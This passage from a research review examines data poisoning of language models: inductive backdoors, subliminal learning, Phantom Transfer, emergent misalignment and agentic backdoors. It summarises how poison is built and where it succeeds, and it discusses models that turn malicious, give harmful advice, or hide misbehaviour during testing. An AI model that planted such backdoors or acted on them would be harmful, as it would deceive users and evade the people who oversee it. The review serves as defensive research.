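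A plausible explanation, from a comment on Schneier's post, is that pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century speakers but nobody who is modern in every respect except when naming birds. It may therefore be simpler for a model to adopt a whole nineteenth-century persona than to learn to use old names only for birds. Hao and Andrews cite similar evidence from a study of emergent misalignment, in which a generally misaligned model consistently fitted narrow, harmful training data better than a narrowly misaligned one.

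Betley and co-workers also describe *inductive backdoors*, in which the model infers both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising. They trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When the input gave the date as the year of the first film, in which the Terminator is a killer, the model adopted the killer's goals.

A defender who searched this training data for a rare string or harmful content would find nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would probably fail too, because it relies on models reproducing memorised triggers, and this model never saw its trigger in training.

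Filtering can sometimes work against such data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model what to look for, and it removed all the Hitler examples with almost no false alarms. However, a defender with no reason to suspect a link to Hitler wouldn't know to look for one. Unpredictable generalisation can also be a problem for the attacker, who may not know what a dataset will do until a model has trained on it.

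### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and co-workers described *subliminal learning*, in which a model learns something that has no apparent connection with its training data. The researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a *student* on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instructions. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

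The effect depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student whose weights were all free to change named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA. Penalties that keep the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, although one would expect them to limit side effects. With 500,000 lists, even the unrestricted student acquired the preference. So the same dataset could have no effect in one developer's training run and a strong effect in another's.

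Students can acquire skills as well as preferences. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues' *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters and then answered general instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy. The paper reports that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student.

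Researchers disagree about how numbers can carry a preference. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, summarise the explanation of Cloud and co-workers, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights θ₀. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + εv, where v is the change that gives it the trait and ε is small. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by about εJv, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to εJᵀJv. The component of that change in the direction of v is proportional to

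vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the input is about. But this covers only one small step, and it assumes a teacher whose weights have changed. The cat-loving teacher has merely received an instruction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation that also works for an instruction. They argue that the instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and that training builds this direction into the student. In their experiments, traits that such a vector could induce directly tended to transfer best (ρ = 0.752). The vectors also helped most in predicting text from the model they came from, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

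*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) weakens this evidence. It also found that steering predicted which preferences would transfer between copies of the same model. But steering explained only 0.3 percentage points of the variation beyond what the strength of the teacher's preference already explained. The correlation may therefore arise because strong preferences are both easy to steer and easy to transfer.

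Two other accounts concern the numbers the teacher writes. A model has too few internal dimensions to represent every token independently, so, according to Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, raising the probability of "owl" can also raise the probability of unrelated tokens, including certain numbers, which the teacher will write slightly more often. Schrodi and colleagues, whom Feng and colleagues cite, trace the effect to the rare positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. These accounts could all be partly right, since entangled tokens could explain why the teacher's numbers change, and a steering vector could explain what the student learns from them.

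### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning through numbers works best when teacher and student share a base model, which makes it less useful to an attacker. In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues presented Phantom Transfer, a variant that works across model families. The teacher generates short answers to ordinary instructions while favouring a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and the researchers remove answers that refer to the target.

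With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74% of its answers to questions about its favourite, Qwen3 14B in 96%, and Gemma 4 12B, a closer relative of the teacher, in only 6%. For Catholicism, the rates were 40% for Llama, 12% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 4. Models trained on clean answers never named either target. None of the 11 defences that screened or rewrote the training data reliably stopped the attack.

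The effect depended on the poison rate, not the number of poisoned examples, as one would expect if the poison changed the model's general attitude. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, since both were 40% poisoned. The attack is therefore impractical for someone who can place only a few documents in a huge corpus. The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, so the most realistic attacker is a dishonest supplier of synthetic data.

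Even the researchers could not predict the results well. The strength of the effect varied widely across 30 public figures, with only a slight tendency to be stronger for figures the model already favored. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher when the target was Stalin, possibly because it would not adopt the persona. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning one subject brought out a preference about another, but it worked much less well when the two subjects were swapped.

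Auditing the finished model worked better than screening the data, at least for the version without a trigger. Direct questions about the model's preferences raised suspicion in every evaluation of that version, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. They worked much less well on the version with a trigger.

### Whether the text gives the preference away

The answers in a Phantom Transfer dataset are ordinary language, so they may contain faint clues to the target. In an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the same team conceded that the attack "isn't strictly subliminal". For example, one answer in the dataset that favours the United Kingdom compares winter to a grey tweed cloak.

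As a reader of the post pointed out, the key question is whether an association exists in the real world or only inside one model. Tweed is associated with Britain, so any model trained on enough text could learn from a mention of it. A link between owls and certain numbers may exist only inside one model, in which case only related models could learn from it. Phantom Transfer works between model families, which favours real-world associations as the explanation. Its errors also favour this explanation, because they landed on closely associated targets. Models trained to love Stalin sometimes preferred Lenin, and some trained to love Catholicism chose Eastern Orthodoxy.

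If so, a careful reader might be able to guess the target. Another participant in the discussion gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the method and 1,000 examples from each of five datasets. It identified the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia when the target was Stalin, and failed to identify Catholicism and Reagan. This was an informal test with very few attempts.

Jürß and Liò found a clearer signal by looking at whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for clean answers to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to the result. With clean answers from the same teacher model, the 20 terms included one related to the true target 97% of the time, and one related to a given wrong target 7% of the time. With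 clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. One difficulty was that teachers expressed the same preference in different vocabulary. For the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's dataset was close to words like "bloke" and "telly", and Gemma's to "antiques" and "vintage".

These traces show that the text contains information about the target, but not that the traces change the student. An experiment by Draganov and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the idea that they do. The researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher favour the target and left its open praise in the data. In most cases, students trained on this text named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time, which was less often than students trained on the much subtler Phantom Transfer data. If favourable associations were all that mattered, the open praise should have worked better,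 and the researchers say they find the result confusing.

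## How researchers judge whether an attack is new

Phantom Transfer is puzzling because nothing in its data seems to explain the effect. Most poisoning results are much easier to explain. Training on pairs of input X and output Y raises the probability of Y given X, and with enough pairs the model will tend to produce Y. The loss on each pair is −log p(Y | X), whether or not Y is harmful. If an experiment replaces a harmless Y with a harmful one and the model learns it, the result mainly confirms that models learn the outputs they are trained on.

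### What ordinary training leaves open

Researchers can use forecasts to measure how surprising an attack's result is. In information theory, an event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits. If well-informed people gave an attack a 90% chance of working, its success conveys about 0.15 bits, whereas its failure would have conveyed about 3.3 bits. The success of an attack they gave a 5% chance conveys about 4.3 bits.

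A model does not always learn the behavior shown in its poisoned examples, although that is the default expectation. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned did not learn to write vulnerable code after a particular year, even though the poisoned examples showed this behavior. Still, a researcher who claims a new attack should be able to name the part of the result that the default expectation does not settle. There are at least six candidates for that part.

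| Possible contribution | What ordinary training leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker access | Whether someone who reaches only an early stage can affect the finished model | Zhang and colleagues poisoned chatbots through pretraining alone |
| Less poison | How few examples are enough | Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents |
| Survival | Whether clean training at later stages removes the behaviour | The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* outlasted three later stages |
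| Behaviour absent from the data | What the model does on subjects that no example mentions | Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code and got malicious advice |
| A new kind of harm | Whether the model can do damage in a real setting | An agent produces a command that would run on the user's computer |
| A rule that predicts results | What will happen in conditions nobody has tried | The poison count matters more than the poison rate for some backdoors |

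A new kind of harm, on its own, adds the least to an attack's novelty, because the training algorithm processes a destructive command like any other string of tokens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that planting a fixed string limits what their study can establish. Such a result can still show defenders that they have to monitor an agent's actions as well as its text.

An attack can also gain on one of these counts by losing on another. Two studies with good baselines show how easily that happens.

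### A baseline for a diffusion model

A *baseline* is the obvious method, run under the same conditions as the new one so that the difference between their results measures the new method's contribution.

In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a less common type of language model, which fills in a row of blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their method changes the training procedure for the poisoned examples. They had no published attack to compare against, so they built a baseline that altered the same share of examples but left the training procedure unchanged. They used the same model and number of training steps for both.

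The table averages the attack success rates over all four combinations of two text collections and two target behaviours. "Fine-tuning" means the attacker started from a clean model and retrained a little under half of its weights.

| Poison rate | Pretraining, plain poisoning | Pretraining, new method | Fine-tuning, plain poisoning | Fine-tuning, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 94.4% | 0.2% | 68.6% |
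| 0.5% | 77.2% | 100% | 15.3% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 81.3% | 97.1% | 42.0% | 95.0% |
| 2.5% | 93.0% | 100% | 66.2% | 95.0% |

At a poison rate of 2.5%, the new method reaches 100%, but in pretraining, plain poisoning accounts for 93 points of that. Without the plain-poisoning baseline, a reader might credit the new method with the full result. The method mainly contributes at low poison rates in pretraining and at all poison rates in fine-tuning.

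The paper describes its results more favorably than its tables support. It reports near-100% success at a poison rate of 0.1%, which is right for three of the four pretraining combinations, but the fourth reached 78.9%. It says plain poisoning "still struggles" with ten times as much poison, but plain poisoning succeeded between 72% and 93% of the time at that rate. Its limitations section calls plain poisoning ineffective against these models and uses this to justify assuming a stronger attacker, one who controls the training process.

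That change of attacker matters more than the wording. The two methods are compared at equal poison rates, but one requires changing the training procedure, which only someone who runs the training can do. As Das and colleagues pointed out about malicious builders, such a person can also poison as much of the data as they like, so a method that needs less poison is worth little to them. A fairer baseline for this attacker would be plain poisoning at 10% or 50%, but the comparison stops at 2.5%. The attacker would gain more from a backdoor that lasts longer when a customer fine-tunes the model on clean data, and Cao and colleagues say that theirs also has this advantage.

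Baselines can also be weak, particularly when the people proposing a method build them. In one set of tests, plain poisoning at a 1% rate taught the model a five-token target 98.4% of the time but a one-token target only 1.6% of the time. It is hard to see why one token should be so much harder to teach than five. In one combination of settings, the success rate of plain poisoning fell from 93% to 72% when the poison rate doubled. That drop is too large to be sampling error, so repeated runs would probably have varied a lot.

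### Selected and random poison in preference training

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who chooses carefully which comparisons to poison needs to poison fewer. For their backdoor attacks, they swapped the better and worse answers in each poisoned comparison and added a trigger to the prompt. The attacks differed only in how they chose the comparisons. In the baseline, they chose them at random. In the others, they used a model trained on the clean data to estimate which comparisons would have the most influence, and poisoned those.

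The dataset had 42,537 comparisons. After a Llama 2 model had trained on the data for five passes, GPT-4 rated its answers to 200 test prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The table gives the average rating.

| Poison rate | Poisoned comparisons (approximate) | Random choice | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
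| 4% | 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selection made no difference at the lowest poisoning rate. At 0.5%, selected poison had as much effect as random poison at 4%, so by this measure selection cut the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of eight. The reduction was slightly smaller when measured by a reward model's score.

The abstract instead compares the 0.5% with the 4% that Rando and Tramèr had needed against PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model, and concludes that DPO is easier to poison. But this comparison changes both the algorithm and the way of choosing examples. Poisoning DPO with randomly chosen examples also took about 4%. Rando and Tramèr had tried similar selection against PPO, however, and found that it didn't help. The new finding is therefore that selection works against DPO but apparently not against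 PPO, which is narrower than "DPO is more vulnerable" and more interesting. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-step structure protects it.

Here too, the attacker needs more access in order to use fewer poisoned examples. To select the examples, they need a model trained on the clean data, and the selection carries over poorly from one model to another. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of examples, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. A hired annotator would rarely have the access this requires. In a second set of attacks, which swapped the answers but added no trigger, even selected poison had to make up 25% of the data to match random poison at 50%, which the researchers call impractical.

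They also reported what didn't work. They tried two refinements of the selection, and neither improved on the simple version.

### Claims to be first

Papers on poisoning often say that they show something "for the first time". Such claims are usually defensible, but they depend on their qualifiers.

Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluate for the first time whether language models can be compromised during pretraining. Taken alone, this claim is too broad, because researchers had poisoned small language models years earlier, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of related work. Others had poisoned large models after pretraining, and Carlini and colleagues had examined whether an attacker could get text into a web-scale corpus. But nobody had poisoned the pretraining of a large model, turned it into a chatbot with clean data, and checked which effects of the poisoning remained.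 Later in the paper, Zhang and colleagues accurately make this narrower claim and add the exception that the attack on safety training did not persist.

The attacker in that study controls a fixed percentage of the data, and models of every size trained on the same number of tokens. The study therefore could not show what happens when data and models grow together.

Souly and colleagues say they are the first to show that poisoning attacks need a near-constant number of documents regardless of dataset size. The gibberish attack they used came from Zhang and colleagues. Earlier papers had reported very small poison counts, such as the five images among 600,000 that Chen and colleagues used in 2017, but a small count at one dataset size cannot show that the count stays the same at another. Souly and colleagues note that none of the post-training studies they reviewed had varied the mixture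 of clean and poisoned data to test this.

The title's claim about "poisoning attacks" is too broad, because the paper tested only backdoors with a rare trigger. Draganov and colleagues later found that the version of Phantom Transfer without a trigger depends on the poison rate. The paper does include a caveat near the end that it explores only a narrow subset of backdoors, but most people who repeat the finding will have read only the title.

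*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* says it is the first to show that "such poisoning" can plant a backdoor that lets an attacker run code through an agent. The word "such" limits the claim to pretraining poisoning, which matters because other researchers had already put backdoors into agents through fine-tuning data and through the stored documents that an agent consults. One of these backdoors leaked users' data. Others had poisoned pretraining data and examined what chatbots wrote. This study combined the two lines of work by poisoning pretraining data and examining an agent's actions.

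Hu and colleagues understate the gap their paper filled. They mistakenly credit both earlier pretraining studies with showing that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test whether it survives realistic post-training.

They also present a new way of writing the poison, as statements instead of examples. The idea comes from earlier work on fine-tuning, in which documents that merely state something can lead a model to act on it. The statements did far better than the examples, which follow the format of Zhang and colleagues and so serve as a baseline. However, the researchers generated the statements in 50 writing styles and the examples in 20, so some of the difference could come from variety.

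### Whether the near-constant count was predictable

Souly and colleagues' result can seem obvious once someone points out that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. Wan and colleagues had already found some evidence for it in 2023 with a toy classifier. A reader of Draganov and colleagues' work used the same reasoning to explain why Phantom Transfer, which has no rare trigger, behaves differently.

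But that explanation came after both results were known. Before then, researchers who understood backdoors well still stated the attacker's budget as a percentage. The argument from rarity also leaves out forgetting, since a model might lose what it learned from one poisoned document while training on billions of tokens of unrelated text before the next. Larger models learn faster, which works in the opposite direction. Nobody could have known without running the experiment which effect would be stronger over a twentyfold range of data.

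There is some evidence that models forget backdoors. When Souly and colleagues trained models with the language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. Its success rate started out nearly perfect in three models and fell at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster at first but ended higher than another's. The researchers declined to generalize from these three models.

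A good theorist might have predicted the direction of the main result, and perhaps some did. The experiment quantified it and ended the habit of measuring the threat by poison rate. Anyone who used that measure would have concluded that larger models were getting safer, which was wrong for this kind of backdoor.

### Referees and experts on emergent misalignment

Judgements of novelty are seldom public, but *Nature* published the referees' reports on emergent misalignment, with replies from Betley and co-workers, as a *Peer Review File*. The referees disagreed about whether the work was new.

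The first referee began with something close to the expected-effect test. The referee argued that this was only one of very many possible results about which training data lead to which behaviour, and that research on data poisoning already contained many of them. Even so, the referee found the step from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising", because the two look so different, and was struck that the effect vanished when users had asked for insecure code. The referee also asked whether most fine-tuning attacks would count as emergent misalignment too. Betley and co-workers replied that earlier attacks had generalised narrowly. A model trained to comply with some harmful requests went on to comply with similar ones, whereas their models misbehaved on topics unrelated to the training data.

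The second referee called the observations "original, but of questionable significance" in the first round of review. By the second round, the referee's main complaint was about novelty. Arditi and co-workers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so the referee thought it unsurprising that narrow training could switch refusal off everywhere.

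Betley and co-workers answered that refusal was the wrong concept. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse complies with harmful requests, while theirs gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They had also tested a jailbroken model as a control and found that it behaved differently. They are clearly right about the concept, but their results support them less strongly, because the jailbroken GPT-4o and the one trained on insecure code had almost the same rate of misaligned answers on the questions fixed in advance. Some of their other arguments, such as the paper's 72 citations in about seven months, have little to do with novelty, since a predictable result can still be cited because it is useful or fashionable.

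The second referee's change of emphasis looks at least partly like hindsight. In the first report, the referee used the discovery about refusal to ask what happens to a model's internal activity under emergent misalignment. In the second, the referee cited the same discovery as a reason to find the result unsurprising. Several follow-up papers had appeared in between, and an effect can easily seem predictable once many teams have reproduced it.

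An explanation is more convincing if it also accounts for the controls. An explanation based on lost refusal must account for why the effect disappears when the same insecure code is requested for a benign reason. The second referee suggested that the educational prompts supply strong harmless cues that override the generalisation. This is possible, but it is a separate explanation that does not follow from anything about refusal.

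Predictions made beforehand avoid this problem. The survey by Betley and colleagues is valuable because it asked experts what they expected before the results were published. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the answers showed the effect was "highly unexpected".

Ed and Anna's summary doesn't say who was surveyed or what they were asked, so it is hard to tell how much this proves. A result might surprise specialists in alignment but not specialists in generalisation. One writer, who thinks of language models as imitating the many kinds of people in their training text, suspects that others who share this view would not be very surprised, though that remark came after the result. It still suggests that a survey should include people with rival theories and ask what rate they expect in each condition, including the controls. Someone who finds 20% misaligned answers astonishing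 might not have been surprised by 5%.

Surprise is also a poor guide to practical importance. In their replies, Betley and co-workers cite a study by Wang and others in which bad examples had to make up 75% of an insecure-code dataset, or 25% of a medical one, before misalignment appeared. They accept that emergent misalignment is unlikely when developers curate their data carefully. It is among the most novel results in the field when judged by whether the behaviour was absent from the data, but among the least impressive when judged by how little poison the attack needs.

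### Amount of poison and difficulty of the goal

Draganov and colleagues complain that people keep being surprised by announcements that a new attack can do something more, and they want a basic science of data poisoning instead. In their view, most papers in the field amount to controlled experiments on how much of a given change to the data is needed to change the model in a chosen way. They want to know how that amount grows as the attacker's aim becomes more sophisticated.

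Nobody can yet predict how hard it would be to achieve a given aim by poisoning a model's training data. About 250 documents can make a model write gibberish, and a fully poisoned dataset can make it favor a politician, but these are modest aims. Draganov and colleagues are more concerned about a model that behaves maliciously, hides this during testing and tries to pass the behavior on to its successor. They say the usual response to this possibility is that it seems hard to do, but that there is no way to say what "hard" means.

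One objection is that "sophistication" mixes up how much poison a behaviour requires with whether the model is capable of that behaviour. Poisoning cannot make a model scheme if it is incapable of scheming. An attack may therefore fail because of the model's limits, in which case the failure is not evidence of how much poison the behaviour requires.

The objection is sound, but it calls for a better definition and does not sink the project. For a goal g and a particular model M, let

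m*(g, M) = min { m : ASR(g, M, m) ≥ s }

where m is the poison count and s is the success rate that counts as success. If the model cannot perform the behaviour at all, m* does not exist. If it can, m* is a number that researchers can compare across goals while they hold the model fixed.

They would also need to measure difficulty separately. Otherwise the theory would be circular, because hard goals would be defined as those that took a lot of poison. They could count the examples needed to teach the same model a harmless behaviour of similar complexity. This would also test novelty. If the harmful behaviour needed about as many examples as the harmless one, the attack would show only the expected effect.

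Researchers can't yet draw such a curve from published results. The known counts are between 50 and 90 examples for a language switch in GPT-3.5, roughly 1,000 for a coding agent that uploads credentials, and hundreds of thousands of short documents for an agent poisoned in pretraining. The order is suggestive, but the models, training stages and definitions of success also differ.

### Replications and negative results

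A surprising result needs more evidence than a predictable one, so replication matters most for the most novel attacks. A replication can repeat the original procedure or test the general claim, and the two can produce different results.

"Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" tested whether emergent misalignment occurs across different models and training methods. The original recipe gave a weak effect in one open model and none in its ordinary chat version. Training on three new datasets of bad advice produced the effect in all nine models tested, which came from three families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training all of a model's weights also produced it, with 36% of answers misaligned in one 14-billion-parameter model, so the restricted form of fine-tuning used in most such studies is not the cause. In the model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, 90% of the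 misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

The critic who objected that the step from one kind of advice to another was short called this a failure to replicate, but also made predictions, which was more useful. One was that a model trained on misaligned answers to harmless questions would still refuse harmful requests unless some of the training examples showed it complying. This prediction is almost the reverse of what the second *Nature* referee assumed, and anyone with the budget to fine-tune a model could test it.

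The new results also weaken the case for calling the effect "emergent". Betley and co-workers defended the term by citing a 2022 definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. An effect that appears in models with half a billion parameters fits that definition poorly, even if it tends to grow with size.

Rechecking a finding critically can narrow it without overturning it. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* did this by showing that the standard test also counts answers that are not signs of emergent misalignment.

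Negative results are most informative when success was expected. *Sleeper Agents* had suggested that a backdoor like the one in Zhang and colleagues' attack on safety training might persist, but they report in their introduction that theirs did not and that the question remains open. If they had reported only the three attacks that persisted, readers would have had a simpler but less accurate picture.

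### Novelty and the risk of publishing

The features that make an attack a research contribution also make it more useful to an attacker. Publishing a method that needs less access or survives more training might help attackers a lot, whereas demonstrating an expected effect helps them very little.

In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues accept that publishing could encourage attackers, since the paper shows that poisoning is easier than people thought. But they say they do not demonstrate a complete attack, because they do not show that the poisoning survives realistic post-training. The attacks they use were already in the literature, and they release no code or data that would help someone carry them out. Other researchers had also already argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical.

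They also argue that publicity should help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Publicity should also keep defenders from being surprised by an attack they had thought impossible.

This defence depends mostly on the attack being old, even though the finding about quantity is new. That finding probably does help defenders more than attackers, because it shows developers that poisoned data can be a threat even when it makes up a tiny share of the training data. The argument about timing is weaker for defenders who have only the finished model and not its training data.

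The defence does not work as well for more novel attacks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* shows that its attack survives post-training, introduces its own way of writing poison and links to its code. Its authors could still argue that the work helps defenders, and they discuss how to screen an agent's commands before it runs them. They could not say that the attack already existed or that it does not reach a finished agent.

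Such statements also need checking against the rest of the paper. Cao and colleagues say they use benign target behaviours and release no automated attack pipeline, but one of their targets is a command that deletes a user's files, and an appendix links to their codebase.

Withholding material also makes it harder for other teams to check the result. Ed and Anna had put their datasets of harmful advice online as plain text, and a reader of their post worried that a crawler might collect them and a developer might train on them by accident. Ed and Anna first compressed the files and later encrypted them, with the password in the instructions for the code, so people can still get the data but a crawler probably won't.
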